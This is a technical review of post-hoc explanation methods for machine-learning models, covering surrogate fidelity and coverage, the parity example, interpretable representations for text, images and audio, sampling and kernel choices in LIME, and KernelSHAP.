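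In one of their experiments, a neural network separated two interlocking crescents of points. They drew circles of different sizes around one point, sampled 2,000 points inside each, and fitted a logistic regression with two coefficients. Fidelity improved as the circle shrank from its largest size. One feature's coefficient was positive in the largest circle and negative in the smaller ones, so whether that feature counted for or against the prediction depended on the size of the circle. They also refitted the regression 500 times at each size on fresh samples of 200 points, and its accuracy varied slightly more as the circle grew.

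Smaller regions also generally gave higher fidelity with fewer non-zero coefficients on a small medical dataset about diabetes. The rest of their evidence comes from toy data, which illustrates the trade-off but doesn't show how strong it is for models that people use. They also measured coverage by the radius of the region, which is not the same as the share of applicants it covers, because a small circle in a crowded part of the data can cover more people than a large one in a sparse part.

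Because of this trade-off, comparing explainers at different coverages can be misleading. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) gives an example with models that decide some cases by readable rules and pass the rest to a black box. Frost and colleagues had compared rule lists with decision trees by taking the largest model of each kind whose error stayed within 0.005 of the black box's. On a dataset of spam emails, their list was slightly less accurate than the tree but covered considerably more emails, so it was unclear which was better. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* tuned both methods carefully, compared them at equal coverage, and found no evidence of a difference.

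### The parity of ten features

How much coverage an explainer must give up depends on the model, and for some models it must give up nearly all of it. One example is a black box that computes parity. It takes ten features, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. It has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible inputs.

Suppose a model outputs 1 if an odd number of its ten binary features are 1, and 0 otherwise. An engineer imitates it with a decision tree of depth 3, which tests at most three features on the way to a leaf and so leaves at least seven unknown. Exactly half of the inputs that reach each leaf have an odd number of ones, because flipping any one of the unknown features turns an odd input into an even one and vice versa. Each leaf's answer is therefore right for exactly half of its inputs. The whole tree agrees with the model on 512 of the 1,024 possible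 inputs, which is no better than always outputting 0.

Even at depth 9, the tree's agreement with the model is still exactly 50%, because every leaf has at least one unknown feature. Agreement reaches 100% only when the tree tests all ten features on every path, which takes 1,024 leaves. A linear surrogate fitted to all the inputs with equal weights does no better than the shallow tree. Its coefficients are all zero, so someone reading it would conclude that no feature matters, even though changing any one feature always reverses the output.

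Now suppose the engineer explains one input and holds seven of its features fixed. Only three features can vary, and a tree with eight leaves matches the model perfectly. But it covers only 8 of the 1,024 inputs. She can extend the coverage by letting more features vary, at a price:

| Features free to vary | Leaves needed for a perfect match | Inputs covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 0.8% |
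| 5 | 32 | 32 | 3.1% |
| 7 | 128 | 128 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 100% |

The tree needs one leaf for every input it covers, so it amounts to a list of the model's answers. Dividing the inputs among many small trees wouldn't shorten the list, though that approach can work for less awkward models.

Yet parity is easy to explain in words: count the ones and see whether the total is odd. A program that does this is very short, so parity has low Kolmogorov complexity, and Rao's theorem doesn't rule out explaining it perfectly. The difficulty comes from testing one feature at a time. If the tree could test whether the number of ones is odd, a single test would be enough. Rao uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure the mental effort an explanation requires, but the loan officer needs an explanation in a particular form, which the shortest program may not have.

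### When a small tree exists

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study how the allowed questions determine what a tree can explain. They take a black box that answers yes or no and a set of simple yes-or-no questions that the tree may ask, and measure complexity by the tree's depth. They then ask how deep the tree must be to reach a given accuracy, whatever the distribution of inputs. Their main theorem applies when the set of questions has a finite VC dimension, a standard limit on how flexible the set is. Thresholds on single features and straight cuts through the data both satisfy it. Exactly one of three things is then true:

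1. For some distribution of inputs, no tree built from these questions gets arbitrarily close to the model.
2. A tree can always get arbitrarily close, but no formula based on the accuracy alone limits how deep it must be.
3. Some fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy.

They illustrate this with a model that answers "yes" inside a disk and "no" outside it. The first case holds if the tree can only test whether a point lies to the left of some vertical line, because it then can't separate points directly above one another. The second holds if the tree can test against any straight line. It can then surround the disk with a polygon, but the polygon needs more sides as the inputs concentrate nearer the disk's edge. The third holds if no input ever falls in a narrow ring just outside the disk, because a single polygon with its sides inside the ring then works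 for every distribution. A bank could rarely guarantee such a gap between the applicants its model accepts and those it refuses.

Surprisingly, there is no case between the second and the third, in which the trees' depth would have to grow slowly as the required accuracy rises. Bressan and colleagues prove that if trees of some fixed depth can do even slightly better than a coin toss under every distribution, then a larger but still fixed depth is enough for any accuracy. The proof resembles boosting, which combines many weak models into a strong one. If a slightly-better-than-chance tree exists for every distribution, then for any finite set of inputs, some mixture of these trees has a majority that is right on every input in the set. A fixed number of trees drawn from the mixture is enough to preserve that majority, and stacking them on top of one another gives a single tree that computes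 their vote.

A fixed depth can still be large. Parity on ten features belongs to the third case, as does every other yes-or-no model of ten binary features, because a tree of depth 10 can always reproduce it. "Interpretable" in the theorem's sense therefore includes a tree with 1,024 leaves. The theorem also assumes that the engineer can choose a new tree for each distribution, so its guarantee doesn't apply if she keeps the old tree when the inputs shift. It concerns global explanations, and only whether a suitable tree exists. Bressan and colleagues don't address how much data or computation finding one would take.

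### Explanations as idealisations

In *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, Oh (2024) accepts that the explanation of a complicated model is wrong somewhere, but denies that this makes it worthless. Scientists regularly learn from models that they know to be false in some respects. Oh holds post-hoc explanations to the same standard, called bounded factivity, which requires an explanation to be true within limits that its users state openly. Users should know where the explanation departs from the model and should test what follows from it.

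Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks on images of pancreatic tissue and used several post-hoc methods to see which parts of the images mattered. Their best network relied mainly on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures, not on the beta cells that most accounts of the disease focus on. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. Klein and colleagues then measured distances in the tissue and found that islets (clusters of hormone-producing cells) lay significantly closer to fat cells in patients with diabetes. They tested this association with statistical models that adjusted for age, sex and body mass index.

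This is good evidence that post-hoc explanations can lead to discoveries, but weaker evidence that they describe the network correctly. Once the researchers had measured the tissue, their finding would have stood even if the network had relied on something else and the explanation had pointed to the fat cells by accident. Oh's argument is explicitly about scientific uses like this one, where people mainly want to understand the disease. The loan applicant, however, wants to understand the model, and no measurement outside the model can make up for a wrong explanation of it.

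Oh also argues that a readable model is in the same position as a post-hoc explanation, since one simplifies the world and the other simplifies a black box, and neither does so perfectly. But the two differ for the applicant. If the bank uses a points table to decide, the table may be wrong about whether she would default, but reading it tells her exactly why she was refused. A surrogate can also be wrong about why she was refused.

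Another difficulty with the comparison to scientific idealisation is that the user of a surrogate with 90% fidelity usually doesn't know how large the errors in the other 10% are or when to expect them. A physicist who ignores air resistance when calculating the fall of a steel ball, by contrast, knows roughly how large the error is and that the same calculation would fail for a feather. Oh concedes that the paper doesn't turn bounded factivity into measurable criteria and relies on a single case study.

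Coverage and fidelity can supply part of what is missing. The eight-leaf tree for parity is a bounded truth in Oh's sense, because it comes with an exact statement of where it holds. For the bank's model the limits would be less exact, but the bank can query the model as often as it likes. It could tell the applicant that for 97% of simulated applicants with two missed payments and an income close to hers, the model's decision depended on whether debt exceeded 40% of income. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations, which would at least keep the bank from claiming too much in its letter.

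## Translating inputs into features a person can read

A surrogate can agree with the black box much less than its size allows, and the loss can begin in the explainer's first component, the interpretable representation. This component converts the explained input into a row of on/off values, and converts altered rows back into inputs that the black box can score. Sokol and Flach (2024) examined both conversions in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*. They found that for text and images a row always converts back to the same altered input, whereas for tables the conversion back involves random choices.

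### Text

Text is the easiest case. A program splits "This is not bad." into four words and represents it as (1, 1, 1, 1), where each 1 marks a word that is present. The row (1, 1, 0, 1) then becomes "This is bad.", and the program only has to store the order of the words. It can delete a word without replacing it because text classifiers accept sentences of any length. Image classifiers can't handle missing pixels, and models of tables usually need a value in every column, so for images and tables the explainer has to replace whatever it removes.

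The engineer still has to decide how to split the text into features. When LIME explained this sentence word by word, its bar chart made "bad" look favourable by itself. If the program treats "not bad" as one feature, it always removes both words together, and the bar chart can show the effect of the phrase but not of either word alone. Sokol and Flach suggest grouping words in this way, or reducing them to their stems, but they did not test how such choices affect fidelity.

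### Why binning cannot be undone

Suppose an applicant owes 30% of her income, and the bank's explainer uses the same three bins as before: under 20%, 20% to 40%, and over 40%. Her debt feature is 1, and an invented applicant's is 1 if their debt is in the same bin as hers and 0 if it isn't. Because a 0 doesn't specify which of the other two bins the debt is in, LIME picks one at random and then draws a figure from within it.

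With forty features, almost no row will repeat in a few thousand samples, so the randomness of these draws acts as noise in the outputs that the surrogate has to fit. Another run draws different values, which changes the coefficients.

The bank can avoid drawing figures from bins by inventing applicants with raw figures and binning them afterwards, but the switches still hold less information than the figures. Suppose the model's output depends only on debt, with a risk of 5% in the lowest bin, 20% in the middle one and 60% in the highest. The three bins describe this model perfectly, but the surrogate receives a 1 for the middle bin and a 0 for the other two. If each bin holds a third of the samples, the best prediction for a 0 is 32.5%, halfway between 5% and 60%, and the surrogate can reproduce only about 6% of the variation in the model's outputs.

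The general limit, leaving the kernel's weights aside, is:

$$R^2_{\max} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(f(z) \mid z')\bigr]}{\operatorname{Var}(f(z))}$$

Here $f(z)$ is the black box's output for a sample and $z'$ is the sample's row of switches. The numerator is the average variation among samples that share a row. No surrogate that receives only the switches can exceed this limit, however flexible. An engineer can estimate the limit before fitting anything by inventing several applicants for each of a few hundred rows and checking how much the black box's outputs differ within each row.

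Merging the bins also makes the explanation depend on the mix of samples. In the same example, with equal numbers of samples from the low and high bins, the surrogate's coefficient indicates that a debt of 20% to 40% lowers the risk by 12.5 percentage points. If three quarters of the samples outside the applicant's bin come from the low one, the coefficient indicates that the same debt raises the risk by 1.25 points, although the model hasn't changed. Sokol and Flach derived this kind of dependence algebraically for a linear surrogate with two features, and they warn that someone could use it to manipulate an explanation. An earlier version of their paper, *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020), adds that cutting a feature into more than three bins brings no benefit with such a surrogate. This is because only the edges of the applicant's own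 bin decide whether a sample gets a 1 or a 0.

### Letting a decision tree choose the bins

By default, LIME divides each numerical feature at its quartiles, so each bin holds a quarter of the dataset. The bin edges therefore depend on the data and not on the model's behavior. If a bank's model rates applicants much less favorably once debt passes 45%, but the upper quartile is 40%, the top bin will mix applicants from both sides of the model's threshold. LIME also uses the same edges for every applicant, which Sokol and Flach compare to cutting up one photograph and applying the outlines to unrelated ones.

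They propose fitting a decision tree to the black box's outputs near the explained case and using the tree's leaves as the regions. A tree is suited to this because it chooses its cut-off points to make the outputs within each leaf as uniform as possible. For a model that returns classes, they measure uniformity with the Gini impurity of a region $H$:

$$\mathcal{L}_G(H) = \sum_{c} p_H(c)\,\bigl(1 - p_H(c)\bigr)$$

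$p_H(c)$ is the share of cases in the region that belong to class $c$. If the model refuses 90% of the applicants in a region, its impurity is 0.18. If it refuses half of them, the impurity is 0.5, the worst possible with two classes. The score for a representation is the average impurity of its regions, weighted by the number of cases in each. For numerical outputs, Sokol and Flach replace impurity with the mean squared distance from the region's average.

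They compared the two kinds of bins on four small datasets about wines, breast tumours, Boston house prices and diabetes. Trees reached a similar uniformity with far fewer regions. On the housing data, a tree with 80 leaves outperformed quartile bins with 441 occupied regions. On the diabetes data, a tree needed 224 leaves to outperform 428 regions.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The diabetes dataset has only 442 patients, so the quartile regions held about one patient each and the leaves about two. Sokol and Flach also scored the trees on the data used to fit them, which favours a method that adapts to the labels. The experiment used the true labels instead of a black box's predictions, which Sokol and Flach consider harmless because a tree can be fitted to any labels. That is a reasonable argument about trees, but the experiment doesn't show how much fidelity a finished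 explainer would gain on a real model.

### The husky that would not disappear

An explainer switches off a segment of a photograph by covering it with a colour, which was grey in the guitar example. According to Sokol and Flach, LIME uses the segment's own mean colour, which can leave most of the picture's information in place.

In the 2020 version of their paper, Sokol and Flach illustrate the problem with a photograph of a husky. The network gave the label "Eskimo dog" a probability of 83%. Covering all but one of the photograph's segments, each in its own mean colour, lowered the probability only to 77%, while covering the same segments in black lowered it to 9%.

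The two colours lead to very different explanations. A linear surrogate that matched the network on the full photograph and the mean-coloured one would divide 6 percentage points among the covered segments, compared with 74 if it matched the network on the full photograph and the black one. Someone reading the mean-colour explanation might conclude that nearly everything outside the one remaining segment was irrelevant, when in fact the explainer had barely hidden it.

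The fall from 83% to 9% may overstate how much information about the husky the network lost, because some of the probability could have moved to a similar breed. An engineer would have to check the other classes to find out.

Filling a segment with its mean colour hides little. A segment whose pixels are already nearly the same colour, such as a patch of snow or a blurred background, barely changes. Neighbouring segments also get slightly different colours, so their outlines remain visible. When Sokol and Flach repeated the husky test in 2024 with 11 segments, the network gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 84% for the full photograph, 78% for the mean-coloured version and 15% for the black version. The probability was still 56% when they gave each covered segment its own random colour. Random colours remove the original ones, so the outlines probably account for much of that 56%.

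Smaller segments make the problem worse, because nearby pixels tend to be similar and a small segment is therefore more uniform. If each segment were a single pixel, replacing every segment with its mean colour would not change the photograph. An engineer who asks for more segments to get a more detailed explanation may thus get one based on weaker changes to the picture.

Sokol and Flach extended the test from the husky to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, with a version of the Inception network as the black box. They cut the photographs into between 5 and 40 segments, covered random selections of them using eleven colouring rules, and measured the squared change in the probability of the network's original first choice. Mean colour consistently changed the output least, and the gap widened as the number of segments grew. The other ten rules gave nearly identical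 results. Random colours for each segment changed the output slightly less than a single colour did, but the average difference was negligible, so the surviving outlines seem to matter more for the husky than for most photographs.

Their advice to avoid mean colour follows from this if the aim is to remove information. But a larger change in output may not make an explanation more faithful, since a black patch also adds something that wasn't in the photograph. The network might respond to blue patches as it does to sky or water. Sokol and Flach accept that how to choose a neutral colour remains an open question. They would prefer to fill the gap with what one would expect to see behind the missing object, but this is hard to automate unless each segment contains a complete object.

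They also use their results to question a well-known demonstration by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which LIME revealed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. LIME removes a patch of snow by covering it with its mean colour, which leaves an off-white patch that still resembles snow, so it might not register any effect from the removal. LIME could therefore miss such a bias, but that is a poor reason to reject the original finding, because weak removal would make snow seem less important than it was, and the explanation still pointed to the snow.

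### Segments that follow objects

The usual segmentation algorithms group pixels by colour and position, and often cut through an object or join part of it to the background. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) replaces them with a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data for general use. Its method, DSEG-LIME, mainly uses Segment Anything, which outlines the objects in a photograph without being told what they are.

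Segment Anything often returns overlapping outlines, such as those of a car and its door. DSEG-LIME measures what share of the door lies inside the car and, if the overlap is large, records the door as a part of the car. It drops segments smaller than 500 pixels and assigns leftover areas to the nearest segment. LIME then runs as usual on the largest objects. If the user wants more detail, DSEG-LIME splits the most important objects into their parts and runs LIME again.

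Knab and colleagues compared it with four conventional algorithms on 100 ImageNet photographs, using the image classifier EfficientNetB4 as the black box. They adjusted the algorithms to produce similar numbers of segments, about 21 per photograph, and highlighted at most three in each explanation. The deletion score is the number of photographs on which hiding the highlighted segments changed the network's answer. The preservation score is the number on which those segments alone were enough to keep it. Incremental deletion hides segments in order of importance and tracks the network's confidence, so a lower score is better. These are the results with ordinary LIME:

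| Segmentation | Deletion | Preservation | Incremental deletion | Mean user rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSEG-LIME | 72 | 77 | 1.12 | 4.16 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 0.81 | 3.01 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 1.57 | 1.99 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 1.49 | 3.25 |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 0.79 | 2.59 |

The improvement in deletion is large and hardly depends on the rest of the explainer, at least for these photographs. Knab and colleagues also tried three LIME variants that change how the explainer samples or fits, and with DSEG-LIME's segments the deletion score stayed between 72 and 74.

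The other scores are mixed. Watershed did slightly better than DSEG-LIME on preservation, and both Watershed and SLIC did better on incremental deletion with ordinary LIME. With the three variants, however, DSEG-LIME scored 0.44 to 0.50 on incremental deletion, better than any rival. Its explanations were less compact, at 0.17 against 0.12 to 0.15, so some of its advantage in deletion may come from hiding more of the picture. It also took nearly twice as long as every alternative except Quickshift.

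The colour used to hide segments may also account for part of the gain. The experiments filled each hidden segment with its mean colour. This removes a dog that is covered by a single segment, but if the dog is divided into a dozen segments, their mean colours still leave a rough image of it. The improvement may therefore come from the combination of segments and colour, and a comparison that used black might find a smaller gap.

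In the user study, 87 people recruited online rated explanations of 20 photographs and gave DSEG-LIME the top rating in 60% of cases. They judged how well each explanation fitted their own understanding of the picture, so their ratings are evidence of plausibility. Knab and colleagues included the deletion and preservation tests because they acknowledge that an explanation people find intuitive may not reflect how the model works. They also report that DSEG-LIME's advantage is less evident for networks that take smaller images, and that conventional segmentation may do better where finding the meaningful parts takes specialist knowledge.

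### Turning off the drums

In music, translating features back into inputs becomes much easier when the features suit the data. An earlier adaptation of LIME treated a recording as a picture, switching on and off rectangles of its spectrogram, a chart of the sound's frequencies over time. But sounds overlap without hiding one another, and the parts of one sound can lie far apart on the chart, so a rectangle rarely matches anything a listener would recognise.

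*audioLIME* (Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer, 2020) used a source-separation program to split the recording into voices and instruments, then cut each track into stretches of time. Four tracks cut into three stretches each would give twelve switches. To turn a row of switches back into sound, audioLIME mixes the parts that are on. It doesn't need a replacement colour for the parts that are off, because it is normal for an instrument to be silent.

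They tested audioLIME on two networks that label music by genre and style, using 100 songs. They gave each network only the few parts that the explanation ranked highest, to see whether it would return the same label. It did so more often with audioLIME's parts than with the rectangles or with parts chosen at random from those with positive weights. One network takes the raw sound wave as input, so rectangles on a spectrogram suit it poorly. audioLIME works with either kind of network because the mixing produces ordinary audio.

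A longer paper on the method, *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020), adds a test with a known right answer. The researchers deliberately confused a model, and audioLIME's explanations accounted for its odd behaviour. The paper also describes a basic limit. audioLIME can show that the vocals led to the label "female vocalist", but not which qualities of the vocals mattered. The separation program also handles only certain instruments and can introduce noises that the network may react to.

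### Readable features and the model's own

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) argues that a representation is interpretable only if the particular person who receives it can understand it. This requirement can conflict with the separate one of matching what the model relies on. A tree fitted to the bank's model might follow it closely by placing the cut-off for debt at 43.7% and combining it with two other conditions, but "over 40% of income" is easier to put in a letter. DSEG-LIME favours readability by taking its segments from a model that is good at outlining things people recognise, whether or not the network being explained works with whole objects. *LMAC-TD* (2024) tries to avoid the conflict for sound by generating the audio of the explanation from the classifier's own internal representations. Someone who can only submit recordings and read the labels can't use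 this method, because it requires access to the classifier's internals.

For tables, an engineer can detect part of the mismatch, because applicants with identical switches get different outputs, which lowers fidelity. This check doesn't work for photographs, because each row of switches produces exactly one picture and one output. A flexible enough surrogate could therefore match the network on every copy while the explanation left out what the network used. With the classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", a surrogate could predict the effect of every grey patch without including the tone as a feature. Someone who suspected the tone could add a switch that changes the whole photograph from sepia to ordinary colours. If the network's output changed when only that switch changed, the patches alone were the wrong features.

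## Sampling and weighting the neighbourhood

Once the readable features are chosen, the neighbourhood depends on both the sampler and the kernel. LIME relies mostly on the kernel to define it. According to *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018), when LIME explains a row of a table without binning, it draws every feature from a bell curve with the mean and spread of the whole dataset. The refused applicant therefore has no influence on which people LIME generates, but the kernel gives more weight to those who resemble her.

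### Invented applicants who could not exist

Sampling each column separately ignores how the columns are related. The bank's explainer may generate a 19-year-old whose account has been open for 25 years. The model returns a probability of default for this person, and the surrogate has to fit that prediction even though no training example constrained it. Relying on unrealistic samples also makes it possible to design a model that the explainer will misrepresent.

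Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues (2020), in *MeLIME*, give an example where sampling points away from the data changes the explanation. They scattered 10,000 points along a spiral and trained a network to predict how far along the spiral a point lies from its two coordinates. The network's R² on held-out points was 0.999. They then used LIME to explain the network's output at a point near the top of one turn, where the spiral runs almost horizontally. A small step along the curve there changes the horizontal coordinate about eight times as much as the vertical one, so they expected the horizontal coordinate to matter more. LIME gave high importance to the vertical coordinate because it had sampled points in the empty space between the turns.

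Their method, MeLIME, replaces LIME's sampler with a generator fitted to the data. On the spiral, it picked the horizontal coordinate and got the direction of its effect right. For tables, the generator picks a real case within a set distance of the explained one and changes it slightly at random. If the table has too many columns for this to work well, MeLIME first compresses them into a few combined ones. For images, it can use a variational autoencoder, a network that turns each input into a short code and reconstructs the input from that code. MeLIME slightly changes the code of the explained picture and decodes the result. For text, it swaps a word for one that occurs in similar contexts.

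Whether LIME was wrong about the spiral depends on what the user wanted to know. The network returns outputs for points between the spiral's turns, and LIME may have described those outputs correctly. Someone checking how a model would handle corrupted records might prefer such samples. A loan applicant wants to know about changes that could happen to her, so MeLIME suits her better.

But realistic samples can also hide what the model uses. A query about an old account with two missed payments would expose the account-age surrogate described earlier, yet a generator that had learned the bank's records well would almost never produce such a customer. MeLIME also needs data similar to the model's training data, so an outsider who can only submit inputs and read outputs cannot use it.

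### Reaching the nearest boundary

To explain a refusal, the surrogate has to learn what separates the applicant from people the model approves. If she is far from the threshold and the sampler stays close to her, it may generate only refusals. Sokol and colleagues' plots of flower data included samples that hardly reached the nearest boundary, and they expect the problem to be common when data have many features. Their samples were also clearly unbalanced between classes, and the surrogate's training has to account for this. If 980 of 1,000 generated applicants are refusals, a surrogate that always predicts refusal is right 98% of the time but explains nothing.

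A sampler that covers the whole dataset finds plenty of approvals, but the surrogate then tends to learn what separates approvals from refusals in general. Laugel and colleagues showed this with a random forest trained on two interlocking crescents of points. LIME produced lines with similar slopes at three points far apart, even though the forest's boundary ran in a different direction at each. The lines matched the forest less well in small circles around the points than in large ones.

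Their replacement, Local Surrogate, looks for the boundary first. It generates points in a sphere around the explained input and enlarges the sphere until the model gives one of them a different class. It then samples evenly in a second sphere centred on that point, and fits the surrogate there. Laugel and colleagues compared it with LIME at its default kernel width and with LIME at a narrower width tuned for each dataset. The scores measure agreement with the model near the explained input, and 1 is perfect:

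| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, tuned width | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Tuning the kernel recovered nearly all of the lost agreement on the crescents but almost none on the other four datasets, where moving the samples recovered much more. As Sokol and colleagues object, LIME ran without its bins, so the table doesn't show how it performs in normal use. The table does suggest that on raw figures a better kernel can't make up for samples in the wrong place. It is also unclear what counts as "near", since the paper gives the radius as 20% of the largest distance in one place and 5% in another.

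Local Surrogate has to find the nearest class boundary, and which boundary is nearest depends on the units of the features. Measuring income in pounds and missed payments as a count may lead to a different boundary than rescaling both. The method also can't be applied in this form to a model that predicts house prices, because such a model has no class boundary.

### A kernel worked through

Suppose a photograph has 11 segments, and the kernel gives each altered copy the weight

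$$\pi = \sqrt{\exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{D}{\sigma}\right)^2\right)}$$

where $D$ is the copy's distance from the original and the width $\sigma$ is 0.25. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, give this width as LIME's default for images. The formula is the one from LIME's objective with a square root added, which makes the weights fall more slowly.

The weights depend strongly on how the engineer measures distance. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two rows of switches. For a copy with $k$ of 11 segments hidden, it is $1 - \sqrt{(11-k)/11}$, which gives 0.047 for one hidden segment and 0.26 for five. Euclidean (straight-line) distance is $\sqrt{k}$, which gives 1 for one hidden segment and 2.24 for five.

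| Segments hidden | Weight with cosine distance | Weight with Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

A kernel width means little unless the engineer also reports the distance measure. With cosine distance, a width of 0.25 gives a broad neighbourhood, in which a copy of the photograph with nearly half its segments missing still gets more than half the weight of the original. The same width with Euclidean distance gives almost no weight to anything but the original.

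Small weights are a problem because LIME's software normally uses ridge regression, which adds the squares of the coefficients to the error as a penalty. Without that penalty, multiplying every weight by the same number would leave the fit unchanged. Suppose hiding the fretboard lowers the probability of "electric guitar" by 0.3. A coefficient of 0.3 adds 0.09 to the penalty. Leaving the coefficient at zero gives a squared error of 0.09 on a copy with only the fretboard hidden, but the weight of 0.0003 reduces that error to about 0.00003. The sum of the weighted error and the penalty is therefore smallest when the coefficient is very close to zero.

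Removing the penalty doesn't solve the problem, because there are too few useful copies. If each segment has an even chance of being hidden, only 11 of the 2,048 possible copies hide exactly one segment. A thousand samples will contain about five of these, too few to cover all 11 segments. A copy with two hidden segments gets about 3,000 times less weight than a copy with one.

In *s-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) applied LIME to a random forest that classified wines. At a neighbourhood width of 0.1, LIME gave every feature a coefficient of zero, producing a degenerate surrogate that predicted the same probability for every input. This contradicts the usual expectation that a model becomes easier to imitate as the neighbourhood shrinks. Gaudel and colleagues attribute this to the way LIME draws samples without regard to the width and weights them afterwards.

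s-LIME sets the size of the neighbourhood in the sampler and weights every sample equally. It also lets the switches take values between 0 and 1. A segment set to 0.9 is a blend of 90% original and 10% black, so a narrow neighbourhood contains many slightly faded pictures rather than copies of the original. As the neighbourhood narrows, the coefficients approach the gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes as each feature changes.

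Gaudel and colleagues compared s-LIME and LIME, each at the width that gave it the highest average R². For AlexNet, an image network, s-LIME scored 0.84 and LIME 0.55 on a set of small colour photographs. For a small network trained on the COMPAS data, the scores were 0.79 and 0.31. For another image network, which classified handwritten digits, there was no gain (0.56 and 0.57). These comparisons favour s-LIME if its best neighbourhood was smaller than LIME's, because a small region is usually easier to imitate. A test with known answers avoids this problem. When the black box was a logistic regression on the COMPAS data, s-LIME recovered all of the features the regression used and LIME recovered 52%.

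The method does little to improve explanations of tree-based models. A tree's output stays constant until an input crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and an explanation fitted in a very narrow neighbourhood gives every feature zero weight, which is correct but useless. On a random forest trained on the COMPAS data, both methods scored 0.30. The bank's model, with its several hundred trees, would have the same problem. Gaudel and colleagues also note that s-LIME can't handle text, since a word can't be partly present.

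### What LIME's coefficients estimate

Even with unlimited samples, a coefficient depends on the kernel. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out exactly how in a simple case. They assumed that the black box is itself a weighted sum, $f(x) = a_1x_1 + \dots + a_dx_d + b$, that the samples come from a bell curve, and that the surrogate sees only whether each figure falls in the same bin as the explained one. They measured distance between the raw figures and used no penalty. As the number of samples grows, the surrogate's coefficient for feature $j$ approaches

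$$\beta_j = \frac{-a_j\theta_j}{\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)} = a_j\,\bigl(\bar{x}_j^{\text{in}} - \bar{x}_j^{\text{out}}\bigr)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the share of the kernel-weighted samples that fall in the explained input's bin, and $\theta_j$ depends on where the edges of the bin lie. The second expression rewrites the first as the model's own coefficient times the difference between the feature's weighted average inside the bin and its weighted average outside.

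A feature that the model ignores has $a_j = 0$ and so gets a coefficient of zero. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this with a model of ten features that computed $10x_1 - 10x_2$. With 10,000 samples and a width of 1, LIME gave non-zero coefficients to only the first two features, apart from sampling noise. But those coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model depends equally strongly on both features. Ranking features by the size of their coefficients would therefore wrongly place the second below the first.

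Reducing the kernel width to 0.53 removed the second feature from the explanation. According to the formula, this happens because the low and high bins are merged, which makes a coefficient depend on the mix of samples. If the weighted samples in the applicant's debt bin average 30% of income, and those outside it are evenly divided between people who owe 10% and people who owe 50%, the two averages are equal and debt gets a coefficient of zero, even though every extra pound of debt raises her risk. Changing the kernel width changes the balance between the low and high groups, which can make the coefficient nonzero again. Drawing more samples doesn't solve the problem, because the formula already describes the result for an arbitrarily large number of samples.

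Garreau and von Luxburg also found that the surrogate usually misses the model's output at the explained input itself, and that taking more samples doesn't eliminate the error. They proved all this only for linear models, but argue that a method with these faults on the simplest models will probably do worse on complicated ones. In a test on a non-linear model of house prices, the results roughly followed the formula at a width of 1.

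*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) studied the default software and again found that LIME gave sound explanations for linear models, but it produced artefacts that could mislead for models that divide the inputs into regions with constant outputs. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derived LIME's coefficients for text and found them meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. It also proved that LIME's explanations are linear in the model, so the explanation of an average of several models is the average of their explanations. For images, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that when the model is smooth, a segment's coefficient resembles the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients, which add up the model's rate of change along a path from a reference image to the one being explained.

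### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, looks like a different method but fits the same kind of weighted linear surrogate to the same on/off switches. Tan and colleagues describe it as LIME without a penalty and with this kernel:

$$\pi(z') = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)}$$

Here, $d$ is the number of features, $|z'|$ is the number that are on, and $\binom{d}{|z'|}$ is the number of rows with that many features on. When all features or none are on, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the surrogate must match the model exactly on the original input and on a baseline where every feature is off.

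For the photograph with 11 segments, KernelSHAP gives a weight of 0.091 to a copy with one segment hidden, 0.0007 to a copy with five hidden, and 0.091 to a copy with ten hidden. Its kernel is symmetrical, so a nearly blank picture gets as much weight as a nearly complete one. LIME's kernel always gives less weight to copies that are farther from the photograph.

This kernel makes the coefficients equal to Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a total among contributors. If the features are switched on one at a time, starting from the baseline, a feature's Shapley value is the change in the output when its turn comes, averaged over all possible orders. The values add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the explained input and the baseline.

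Suppose a reference applicant has a 10% risk of default. High debt alone or two missed payments alone would raise the risk to 20%, and both together would raise it to 60%. Whichever factor is added first raises the risk by 10 points and the other raises it by 40, so each gets the average, 25, as its Shapley value, and the two values add up to the whole difference of 50. LIME with a very narrow kernel and no penalty would compare an applicant who has both factors only with people who lack one of them. Removing either factor lowers her risk by 40 points, so each would get a coefficient of 40.

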